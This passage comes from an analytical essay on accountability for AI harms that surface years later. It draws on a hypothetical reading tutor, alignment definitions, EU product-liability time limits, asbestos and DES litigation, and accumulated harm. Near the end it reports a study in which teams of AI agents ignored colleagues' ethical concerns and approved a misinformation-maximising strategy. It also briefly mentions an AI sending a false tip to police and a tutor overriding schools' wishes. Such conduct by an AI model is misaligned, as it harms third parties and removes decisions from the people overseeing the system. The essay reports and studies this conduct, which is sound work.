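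Whether this is right depends on what "alignment" means. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), calls a system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This sense, intent alignment, concerns the system's aims, so an aligned system can still make mistakes about the world. The tutor seems to be aligned in this sense, since everything it did was aimed at teaching children to read, as the vendor wanted.

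Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, contrasts this with a consequence-sensitive sense, in which behaviour can count as misaligned because its outcomes harm individuals or society. He notes that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR have recently used definitions closer to the narrower sense. They classify unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. By that standard, the Philadelphia tip, which ended up in a spam folder, was misaligned, while a tutor that set back thousands of people was not. Someone who values alignment as a way to prevent harm may find this perverse, which gives the objection some support.

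Korinek and Balwit, an economist and a researcher on AI governance, distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the system pursues. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if it harms others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but carries on. Because the model achieves the goal he gave it, Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment.

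In another version, Mark is dismayed by what he learns, and the paper discusses this as a problem of direct alignment because he had not worked out his own goals. The software could be identical in both versions. The tutor's vendor resembles the dismayed Mark, so the objector can argue that the tutor failed even by the operator's own standard.

In Korinek and Balwit's account of delegation, someone who delegates a task has to identify what they want, convey it to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. The objector thinks the vendor failed at the first step. But if the vendor had specified that the tutor must raise reading scores without weakening pupils' ability to study, the tutor would have come out the same, because no one knew that early hints could weaken that ability. The vendor lacked a fact about children, and stating its goal more clearly would not have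 supplied it.

The tutor does not clearly fail social alignment either. Korinek and Balwit define social alignment by the goals a system pursues, and most societies share the goal of better reading. The tutor would fail if the definition required a system to actually secure the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark of this general kind, ideal social alignment, which is based on welfare economics, and they consider it unattainable in practice.

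In a 2021 exchange with Christiano on a similar question, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy of automated companies that each succeed by their own standards but together use up what humans need to survive. He argued that aligning each system with its owner would not be enough to prevent this. Christiano doubted that the systems in the story were aligned in his sense. He argued that systems really trying to serve their owners would help them see the danger and avoid it. This reply is plausible for systems that understand the economy better than their owners do. It would apply to the tutor only if the tutor could also have foreseen the danger it posed.

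### Judging alignment in hindsight

Großmann's more general reason for refusing to infer misalignment from bad outcomes is that nobody can observe an intention directly. The word "intention" can also mean an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended" after it happens. Misalignment then becomes a label for whatever went wrong, and no one can test a system for it.

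He compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known when they took it. Judging this way is hard even for people who try. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), the psychologist Kim Kamin and the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. They told a second group that a flood had occurred and asked whether the city had been negligent in not paying. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the decision not to pay negligent.

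A definition of alignment that depends on consequences must also specify how long to wait before judging. Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 inventing the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, which human researchers published in 2017. People in 2000 could reasonably have called the invention aligned with their intentions. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based only on eventual consequences would count the system as misaligned.

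The tutor raises the same difficulty. Judged only by consequences that have already appeared, it is aligned from 2027 until 2041 and misaligned from 2042. Suppose that by 2060 the former pupils, having read more all their lives, have overtaken other people their age in everything, including unaided study. The tutor would then be aligned again, even though no one had used it for decades.

This argument isn't quite decisive, because many useful concepts work in the way Großmann objects to. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, caused severe birth defects. We say that it was unsafe for them from the start and that doctors discovered this later. An objector can likewise say that the tutor was misaligned in 2027 and that researchers found out in 2042. She can also choose a time horizon, such as the users' lifetimes, and accept that any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

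But this version of the concept cannot fully support the objection. Thalidomide's makers could have run tests that would have revealed some of the danger, but nobody can check a tutor before release for a property that depends on what happens to a seven-year-old over a lifetime. The vendor therefore could not have been expected to certify that property, and finding that the tutor lacked it would not show that anyone did their job badly.

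There is still no one to question under the wider definition. If the tutor was misaligned in this sense, it moves to the lower row of the table but stays in the same column. The former pupils would learn that their tutor had been misaligned, but the vendor would still have been liquidated in 2034. Step 1 is true if it means that the tutor was aligned with a target its designers fixed in advance. It is false under the consequence-sensitive definition, and the conclusion then has to drop the words "although alignment succeeded" but can keep the claim that no one is in a position to answer.

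### The algorithm that predicted cost

A harmful system can still be called misaligned even if its target was fixed in advance, as a well-known case from American health care shows. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to find the patients with the greatest health needs and give them extra help with complicated conditions. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more.

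In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm used to select patients for extra help. They compared its risk scores with the medical records of patients at a large hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so a low predicted cost often concealed a serious need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

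This algorithm was aligned with the goal of predicting cost, but the programme was meant from the beginning to find the patients who most needed help, and the algorithm was not aligned with that purpose. The objector is right about this case, and calling the algorithm "aligned" because it hit its numerical target would be a poor defence.

The health algorithm differs from the tutor in when someone could have discovered the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing two sets of records that already existed, and the developer could have made the same comparison. For the tutor, the decisive evidence came from the pupils' lives up to 2042. This suggests applying step 1 by asking whether anyone could have checked the target against the purpose, using information available or reasonably obtainable at the time. The test is demanding, and a vendor that never spent a term observing pupils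 work without the tutor might fail it. If such a trial would have revealed the problem, the tutor belongs with the health algorithm.

The developer could also answer for its algorithm, despite the error in the choice of target, because it still existed, had the data and could change the product. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on its own national data, confirmed the result, and worked with them on a version that combined predicted cost with measures of health. That version reduced the bias by 84 per cent on the researchers' measure.

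### Would a better system have warned its makers?

The objector can still say that the tutor was not good enough. A more capable tutor that understood children could tell the vendor in 2027 that pupils who get a hint within seconds may never learn to persist with a difficult page, and recommend a trial with slower hints. An experienced teacher might have made the same prediction. If the vendor ran the trial and changed the design, the pupils would come to no harm and no one would need to answer for any. Better systems could make cases like the tutor's rarer in this way, which is a good reason to want them.

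How far they could do so depends partly on whether the relevant facts exist yet. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction. This looks harmless, but the same capability becomes dangerous when a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction. Similarly, the former pupils' weakness might matter mainly because universities abandoned most of their teaching in the 2030s and left students to work alone. A system in 2027 could have listed this among hundreds of possibilities, but it would have had little basis for singling it out, and a vendor that received that many warnings would probably have ignored most of them.

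A warning also has to make sense to the people who receive it. Conitzer, a computer scientist, explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* through imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. He asks how people could sensibly instruct a superintelligent AI when it would have options they cannot conceive of. He is not writing about accountability, but his examples bear on it.

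In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants. They do everything the ants would ask for in their own terms. But the humans have never studied disease, and when one strikes, the colonies collapse. In the fourth memoir, the humans are free to study the world but may help only by passing on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection because the ants have no concept that would make sense of it, and a fungus kills the ants.

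The first memoir shows why alignment is hard to define. The humans meet the target that the ants set in advance, so they are aligned by the standard that supports step 1, but the ants still die. Conitzer thinks this kind of alignment falls short of what the humans could have achieved. But a wider definition would have to rely on what the ants would want if they understood things they cannot understand. In the seventh memoir, a human council decides such questions by interpreting the little that the ants can communicate, and at least one of its decisions was controversial among its members.

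The ants also could not understand an explanation if they were given one. In another memoir, humans breed anteaters on farms so that they can enjoy killing the animals near the colonies, and Conitzer observes that no one could explain this to the ants even after the fact. An account is of little use to a forum that cannot follow it. If people ever depended on a system that was as far beyond them as humans are beyond ants, its makers might be alive, well documented and willing to talk, and still be unable to give an explanation that anyone could assess. In the tutor's case, a parliamentary committee could easily understand that children had come to rely on hints.

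Even a clear and accurate warning has no effect unless someone acts on it. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark learned what his recommendation model was doing and changed nothing. If the vendor had received the tutor's warning and suppressed it, the vendor would have been at fault, and step 1's claim about negligence would be false.

Suppose, finally, that the vendor takes the warning seriously. The tutor estimates that pupils' reading will almost certainly improve, but that there is a one-in-ten chance their study habits will suffer. Somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk for seven-year-olds, who cannot be expected to weigh it themselves. If the vendor and the schools go ahead and the harm occurs, the former pupils will want them to explain their decision. If the tutor instead delays its hints against the schools' wishes, it takes the decision away from people who could have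 been asked about it, and pupils who read less well as a result may have a complaint of their own. If someone keeps the file, the warning would at least give investigators in 2042 a dated record of what the vendor knew.

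## How effects outlast the means of holding someone to account

Keeping such a file for fifteen years is hard. According to step 4 of the argument, no party meets the five conditions for being in a position to answer when the harm appears. Whether that is true depends partly on when the harm appears, because most of the conditions can stop being met over time. Companies close, servers delete logs on a schedule, rights to sue expire, and retired engineers forget why they chose one design over another.

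### How long each part lasts

Accountability needs an actor, a record of what they did and a forum with the power to question them. To win compensation in court, the people harmed also need a legal claim that has not expired. Each of these lasts for a limited time. The tutor's vendor lasts seven years, from 2027 to 2034, while parliament will probably still exist after everyone involved has died. The latency of the harm, meaning the time between the act and when people can recognise the harm, is fifteen years.

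A gap opens once the latency exceeds the shortest of these lifetimes, counting only the parts that nobody can replace. If the vendor shredded its test results in 2030 but the regulator had a copy, investigators would lose nothing. A parliament can even pass a law that revives an expired claim. But nobody can replace the lead designer's reasons if she dies without having written them down or told anyone.

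A little notation helps when there are several parties. Let T(p, c) be the date on which party p stops meeting condition c, allowing for any replacements. If the party never met the condition, count the date as already past. A party can answer until the earliest of its five dates, and someone can answer for as long as at least one party can. The last date on which any single party can answer is therefore:

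max over p of [ min over c of T(p, c) ]

Step 4 is true for single parties if the harm appears after that date. The vendor's date is 2034. The designer never had the authority to offer the pupils a remedy, and the schools never knew how the tutor chose its hints, so neither ever met all five conditions. If the regulator can offer a remedy and appear before parliament, but its file on the tutor disappears in 2037, no single party can give a full answer in 2042.

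A critic could reply that the designer, the schools and the state can answer together. On that proposal it is enough for each condition to have somebody who meets it, and the last date becomes:

min over c of [ max over p of T(p, c) ]

This date is never earlier than the first one, since a group can do whatever its longest-lasting member could do alone. In the tutor case it may be much later, because the state has money and authority, the schools are still open, and the designer remembers. The group can answer in 2042 if she lives until 2050 with her memory intact, but not if she died in 2039, two years after the file disappeared. Whether step 4 is true would then depend on the health of one retired engineer and, separately, on whether anyone had organised the group.

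The latency can also grow. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that some of the most serious failures of AI systems build up over long periods of use and weaken the means by which people would have noticed them. Their perspective paper offers a framework and doesn't estimate how common such failures are, but the tutor case shows how one could happen. Researchers found the tutor's effect by comparing its former pupils with other people their age. If every school in the country had adopted it, there would have been nobody to compare them with. If schools had also stopped setting unaided homework, teachers would have lost their best chance of noticing the problem. The effect might then have gone undiscovered until 2055, 21 years after the vendor closed in 2034.

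### The clocks in present law

Suppose the schools are in the European Union, whose AI Act places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Suppose also, in the former pupils' favour, that the duties cover the tutor even if some schools adopted it earlier in 2027.

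Article 19 of the Act requires the provider, here the vendor, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The amended Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market (*Article 18*, published online by the Future of Life Institute). If the provider goes bankrupt before then, each member state sets the conditions under which the documents stay available. The amending regulation also simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms, so a small vendor might leave little documentation (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). Article 72 of the Act requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime.

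A second law, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so it would cover the tutor.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for the developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. The table shows how much of the tutor case each of these rules would cover.

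| Rule | When the clock starts | Length | Result for the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19: automatic logs | When the system creates the log | At least 6 months | The vendor may delete the first logs in 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18: technical documentation | When the system goes on the market | 10 years | Duty ends in 2037 |
| AI Act, Article 72: post-market monitoring | When the system goes on the market | The system's lifetime | Nobody left to do it after 2034 |
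| Product Liability Directive, Article 16: limitation period | When the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable | 3 years | Probably 2042 to 2045 |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 17(1): expiry period | When the product goes on the market | 10 years | Ends in 2037 |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 17(2): expiry period for latent personal injury | When the product goes on the market | 25 years | Ends in 2052 |
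| Product Liability Directive, Article 11(1)(e): defence for undiscoverable defects | No clock; the test is what science could discover at launch or while the manufacturer controlled the product | None | Knowledge up to 2034 may count |
| California, SB 53: incident report | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | No incident to report |
| New York, RAISE Act: incident report | When the developer learns of a safety incident | 72 hours | No incident to report |

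The two American laws would probably not cover the vendor, though they might cover a company whose model the tutor ran on. The larger problem is that their deadlines run from an event. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of people who could die or suffer serious injury in a single incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police happened on a particular day, and Anthropic could count the days from when it found the tip. The pupils' study habits weakened gradually over thousands of lessons. The first event that anyone could date is the publication of the research in 2042, when the company that ran the tutor has been gone for eight years.

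Post-market monitoring is more promising because a provider has to collect data even when nothing has gone wrong. A vendor that had regularly tested how pupils did without the tutor might have seen the effect early. But the duty covers the system's performance, and this system performed well by the measures everyone was using. The duty also doesn't clearly require a provider to follow children for years after they stop using the product.

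### The tutor case year by year

The first records are lost in 2028, when the vendor may delete the logs of the earliest lessons. No one objects, because there is not yet a reason to want them. The logs would have shown how quickly each child got a hint and what the child did next. The technical documentation would describe how the tutor chose its hints in general, but not what happened to any particular seven-year-old.

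From then until 2034 the accountability relation is otherwise intact. The vendor exists, has its files and would have to respond to the regulator. After it closes, the documentation is available only on the terms the member state has set for bankrupt providers. In 2037 the duty to keep the documentation ends, and so does the ordinary ten-year period for product claims. The pupil who was seven at the start is then seventeen and does not know that anything is wrong. If the vendor had substantially modified the tutor in 2031, the ten years would have restarted and ended in 2041, a year before the discovery.

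In 2042, the former pupils may still be in time to sue, though they would be likely to lose. Their three-year limitation period has probably only just begun, and the longer expiry period runs until 2052.

The 25-year period applies only to latent personal injury, which the European Parliament describes in its summary as cases where medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and being bad at studying alone is unlikely to qualify. The former pupils would also have to show that the tutor was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people have a right to expect. Even then, the manufacturer could escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the relevant time. That would be easy to prove in the tutor case, although member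 states may remove this defence for particular categories of product.

More fundamentally, there is no manufacturer left to sue. The directive also allows claims against the maker of a defective component, so a surviving company that supplied the underlying AI model could be sued. But a component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the early hints were the vendor's idea. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims of firms that no longer exist.

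By the time anyone needed the logs, they could have been gone for fourteen years, and the company had been closed for eight. The claim may still be within the fixed time limits, but there is nobody to bring it against and little evidence to support it.

### Claims that expire before anyone can know of them

The law is harsher for products already on the market. The previous Product Liability Directive, from 1985, still governs them, and its ten-year cut-off has no exception for latent injury. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld that cut-off in March 2026, in a case that Dilworth (2026) summarises for British lawyers in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*.

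The claimant received a vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur in March 2003, reported symptoms from 2004, and was diagnosed in 2008 with a muscle condition involving residual aluminium from a vaccine. In 2016 a French expert procedure concluded that nobody could establish that the vaccine had caused the illness. The claimant sued in 2020, seventeen years after the injection. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that an unconditional ten-year limit does not respect the essence of the right to a remedy if a person's disease is still progressing when the limit expires, but the judges disagreed.

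In *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive*, the law firm Linklaters welcomed the ruling and explained the reasons for such limits. Liability without fault burdens manufacturers more than ordinary liability does, and a time limit keeps it insurable and avoids discouraging new technology. Safety standards also rise over time, which makes it hard to judge an old product fairly. A claimant can stop the ten-year clock by starting proceedings, perhaps only for a declaration that the manufacturer is liable.

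That last point is reasonable for someone who fell ill within a year or so, like the vaccine claimant, but it doesn't help people who feel well. A seventeen-year-old former pupil in 2037 could hardly ask a court to declare a company liable for a weakness that no one had noticed.

The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, has been more sympathetic to such people. Hans Moor worked with asbestos in Switzerland until 1978. Doctors diagnosed his cancer in 2004, and he sued his former employer in 2005, shortly before he died at 58. Swiss courts rejected the claim because the ten-year limit ran from the exposure, so his right to sue had ended sixteen years before the diagnosis. The Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014) recounts how his family took the case to the European Court and won. MLL News' *A recent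 decision of the European Court of Human Rights* gives the central reasoning, that a court calculating the time limit should take into account a person's inability to know of a disease.

Ten years later, in *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland again because Swiss courts had again counted ten years from the end of the harmful act. This time the victim had lived beside an asbestos plant, in a house he rented from the plant's owner, Eternit. In both cases the court held that Switzerland had wrongly kept the families from having a court decide whether Eternit or Moor's employer was liable. It did not hold either of them liable itself. Switzerland's highest court has since told a court in the canton of Glarus to re-examine the second case, according to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling*.

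Switzerland has also lengthened its limit for personal injury, to twenty years from the act and three from the victim's knowledge. Moor's claim would still have expired, in 1998. A 25-year period like the one in the new EU directive, counted from his last exposure, would have ended in 2003, the year before his diagnosis. Swissinfo reports that asbestos can take 15 to 45 years or more to cause pleural cancer, and that science recognises no maximum. A longer fixed period means fewer people lose their claim before they know they have one, but some always will. A limit counted only from the victim's knowledge would work however long the disease took to appear, but it would leave manufacturers open to claims indefinitely, which the cut-offs are meant to prevent.

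The vaccine ruling confirmed that a victim can also bring an ordinary claim based on fault, for instance against a manufacturer that kept selling a product it knew to be defective. The directive's ten-year cut-off does not apply to such claims, although national law sets its own limits. This is little help to the former pupils, because the vendor was not at fault.

### Evidence that accountability decays

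The tutor's timetable is invented, but Nguyen and colleagues describe accountability for AI decaying in this way and call it "diachronic erosion". They mean that the arrangements for holding people to account get worse over time, as developers hand a system over to others, the model drifts, updates change it and standards fall behind. They distinguish this from cases where an AI system is too fast or too complex for people to oversee even at a single moment. They originally treated the two as one category, but split it after finding different patterns in the interviews.

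One of their interviewees, a researcher on responsible AI, described a developer who sets a model's initial parameters and leaves it to learn from new data for six months, and asked whether the developer is still accountable for it. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that erosion is faster if the system was obscure to begin with. If nobody ever fully understood a system, an organisation that relies on documents and staff memories to explain it will become unable to do so after losing fewer of them.

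The evidence for this is limited. Of the 315 passages the study coded in the literature, eight concerned diachronic erosion, compared with 54 on the opacity of AI systems. In the interviews, it was 13 out of 248. The interviewees had worked with AI for six years on average, and none for more than twenty, so few of them can have watched anyone try to answer for a system fifteen years after its launch. The study supports the view that accountability can weaken within months or a few years of ordinary use, but it provides much less evidence about what happens over decades.

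Nguyen and colleagues think some of these conditions can be repaired. They hold that accountability is impossible under any arrangement only when every candidate for it lacks a capacity it requires, as when the only candidate is software that cannot experience punishment. They consider most of their conditions less severe than that but beyond what existing measures can fix, so people would have to change the rules or the incentives. The loss of a file differs from software's inability to suffer because someone could have kept the file.

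Farrag and Saber report how long particular records last. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, states no expiry date for the text of a change or for the record that someone merged it into the main program. But it keeps the audit-log entry for a review for only 180 days, and the log of certain lower-level operations for only seven days. If an automated check waits 30 days for someone's approval, GitHub deletes it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, issues digital tokens that prove which run of the agent made a request, and these expire after five minutes.

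A year after a bad change, an investigator relying on these records could still read every line of the code but might be unable to find out who approved it. Even before the entry expires, it shows that someone submitted a review but not whether they endorsed the change or just commented on it. If the tutor's code survived in the same way until 2042, the former pupils could learn that a hint appeared after four seconds but not why anyone thought four seconds was right.

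These figures come from documentation, and practice may differ. A careful company can copy its logs elsewhere and keep them as long as it likes. Farrag and Saber were also less reliable about what the documents omitted than about what they contained, since other readers refuted five of their eight claims that something was absent. This problem does not affect the retention periods, which the vendors state outright.

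### Too much to answer for, or too late

Another explanation for why accountability fails is that AI expands consequential action faster than institutions can govern it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes this gap as widening. Producing another AI decision takes almost no effort, but properly answering the person it affects takes someone's attention, expertise and authority. The essay mentions a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every patient who disputed a rejection needed an individual review.

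The essay proposes a measure, "accountability elasticity", of how much an institution's capacity to explain and correct its decisions grows as its system does more, but gives no formula for it. It suggests asking which of the institution's means of accountability would also grow if use of the system increased a hundredfold. If none would, the institution is falling behind.

Scale explains the Cigna case well but the tutor case badly. If only a single class of thirty had used the tutor, the vendor would still have closed in 2034, and those thirty people would be no better able to question it in 2042 than the 200,000 are. Hiring more staff would be a sensible response to a backlog of appeals, but no number of investigators can read a log that the vendor deleted in 2028. One could also ask which means of accountability would still work if the harm took fifteen years to appear instead of one.

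Scale may even help people whose harm is slow. With 200,000 former pupils, researchers have enough cases to detect a modest difference that would be invisible in a class of thirty, and since the pupils all have the same question about the same design, one inquiry could answer it for everybody. The essay's paragraph on time concerns AI agents that make several decisions so quickly that the chance to intervene has passed before a person sees the result. The former pupils have a different problem, which is the long wait before anyone could see that something was wrong.

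### Asbestos and DES

The best evidence against step 4 is that courts have held companies to account after very long delays. In 1973 a US appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos manufacturers for Clarence Borel, who had begun work as an insulator in 1936. The litigation over diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a more extreme example, because the people harmed had not been born when their mothers took the drug.

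Until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. That year Arthur Herbst and colleagues published a study of eight young women in Boston with a vaginal cancer that is very rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer.

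Many of the daughters who later sued could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken, because some 200 companies had made DES and the prescriptions were decades old. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let such a claim go ahead anyway. Under the court's rule, known as market-share liability, if a daughter sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

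New York also dealt with the time limit. In 1986 its legislature reopened expired DES claims for one year, along with claims over asbestos and a few other substances, and the state's highest court upheld this in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). A critic of step 4 can fairly say that courts and legislatures can still hold someone to account despite lost records and expired claims if they care enough.

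But market-share liability works only against defendants that still exist, and Abbott and Eli Lilly were large companies that had stayed in business. In *Hymowitz* the court held that each company owed no more than its own share, even if a victim went without full compensation because other manufacturers had closed. The rule wouldn't help the former pupils. They already know who made the tutor, and because its only vendor held the whole market in question, nobody is left to pay any of the compensation.

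The two cases also differ in fault. The court in Borel's case held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and found that they should have warned the workers, whereas no expert in 2027 could have told the vendor what the tutor would do.

The former pupils would be in a much better position if the vendor had survived, but they would still lack the kind of proof that the DES daughters had. The daughters' cancer was so rare in young women that a case was itself strong evidence of the cause. Lawyers call this a signature disease. Another is mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining of the lungs that asbestos causes. Poor study habits have too many common causes to serve as evidence in this way, so researchers in 2042 can show that the former pupils do worse as a group, but not which of them would have struggled anyway. A twenty-two-year-old may give up on a hard chapter because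 of the tutor, because she has had a phone since she was nine, or because her university never taught her how to read such a chapter.

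## How acceptable actions add up to harm that belongs to no one

So far, delay has been the main obstacle to finding someone who can answer to the former pupils. But step 4 of the argument might be true even without delay, if so many people contributed to the harm that none of them can answer for it.

A different version of the case separates the two problems. In it, the 200,000 pupils use forty learning programs, each from a different vendor, and each program makes them slightly quicker to look for help. Researchers still find the weakness in 2042, but this time all forty vendors are in business and have kept their files.

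### Accumulation: harm in imperceptible amounts

The best-known example of harm that builds up this way is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

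Parfit thinks the torturers act as wrongly as ever, and he considers two explanations. The first adds up each torturer's tiny effects on a thousand people. It works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which some people deny. It also implies that a lone torturer acts wrongly if he presses the button once when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Parfit is inclined to agree but knows many people who would not. He therefore prefers the second explanation, that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes the suffering. This explanation applies only if each member knows the facts and believes that enough of the others will act.

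The forty vendors lacked that knowledge in 2027, so by Parfit's test none of them acted wrongly then, although each contributed to the outcome. Once the researchers publish in 2042, a vendor that keeps selling the same program, knowing that the other thirty-nine do too, acts wrongly, even though its contribution is no larger than before.

A vendor testing only its own program would have struggled to discover the harm sooner. Suppose that 60 per cent of pupils who use none of the programs can finish a hard chapter unaided, and that each program lowers the figure by half a percentage point. Even if the effect showed at once, the vendor would need about 150,000 pupils in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting it by ordinary statistical standards. All forty programs together lower the figure to 40 per cent, so a test of the whole set would need only about a hundred pupils in each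 group. An education ministry could easily afford that test, but no vendor would have a reason to run it.

Half a percentage point also matters, because it means each vendor stopped about a thousand of the 200,000 pupils from finishing the chapter, though nobody could tell which ones.

Each vendor can explain its own program and compensate for its own share of the harm, but none can explain or repair the whole. If the former pupils want a single party to answer for all of it, step 4 may have been true since 2027, even without any delay. The main exception would be a regulator that approved all forty programs and could have considered them together. Step 4 is false if the former pupils will accept an answer from the vendors as a group and someone can get the forty companies to cooperate.

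### Feedback: when a system changes the evidence about itself

An early example of feedback came from police forces that used software to predict where crime would occur and send officers there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why such software can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

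In an invented example, two districts each have ten burglaries a week. By chance, the records start at twelve for the first district and ten for the second, and the software sends the only patrol to whichever district has more on record. The patrol therefore always goes to the first district, where it records ten burglaries a week, and it records none in the second. After a year, the records show 532 burglaries in the first district and ten in the second. Großmann stresses that the loop can run away even if officers record crime accurately wherever they are, as they do here.

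Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. They also showed how to prevent the loop by adjusting the data before it goes into the software, without changing the software.

The police department in this example still exists, has its files and can appear before a council. But if asked why it patrolled one district so heavily, it will point in good faith to 532 burglaries. An investigator would need evidence from outside the loop, such as a survey of burglary victims in both districts, so keeping the files longer would not help. The department might also be at fault, since anyone who has bought such software since 2017 could have read about the problem beforehand.

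A system can also change the values by which people judge it, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Suppose that by 2042 most adults have grown up with learning programs and think of unaided study roughly as people now think of long division by hand. A parliamentary committee might then hear the former pupils' complaint and find no serious harm. This threatens step 2 of the argument, which requires a serious harm. It is hard to say whether the committee would be wrong. People sometimes have good reasons to stop valuing a skill, and a committee that applied the standards of 2027 would be imposing its predecessors' values. But if the programs caused the change in attitude, their makers can hardly cite it as independent evidence that the programs did no harm.

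### Interaction: teams of agents

When harm accumulates, each contribution would be much the same without the others. AI systems that work together also affect one another's behavior. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by comparing single AI agents with teams built from the same model. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured alignment by how well the work followed Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

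In all twelve tasks, business goals conflicted with ethical ones. In ten, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, the consultancy had to propose how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profit margins, which the lender Countrywide Financial had once done by discriminating against borrowers. In the teams, copies of the model acted as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. The other two tasks were programming jobs. One was to build a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to build a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

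With Claude Opus 4.1, teams served the business goals better than single agents but followed the constitution less well. An AI grader scored the ethics of the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. This was partly because single agents refused the work more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

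Judging by the transcripts, there seem to be two causes. First, managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints that nobody wrote into a task tended to be lost. An agent that only had to produce a financial projection did not consider whom the plan might hurt. Second, when other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a second agent to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

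The effect varied by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical disadvantage on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. OpenAI's GPT models showed a gap in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out conflicts between profit and ethics, so the results provide little evidence of how often real teams of agents go wrong. They do show that testing one agent alone is a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

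Step 4 would not be true of these teams, because whoever sets up an AI consultancy is an obvious person to question, and the emails between its agents record which concerns the others ignored. Responsibility is harder to assign if the agents have many different owners.

### Interaction: agents that follow the majority

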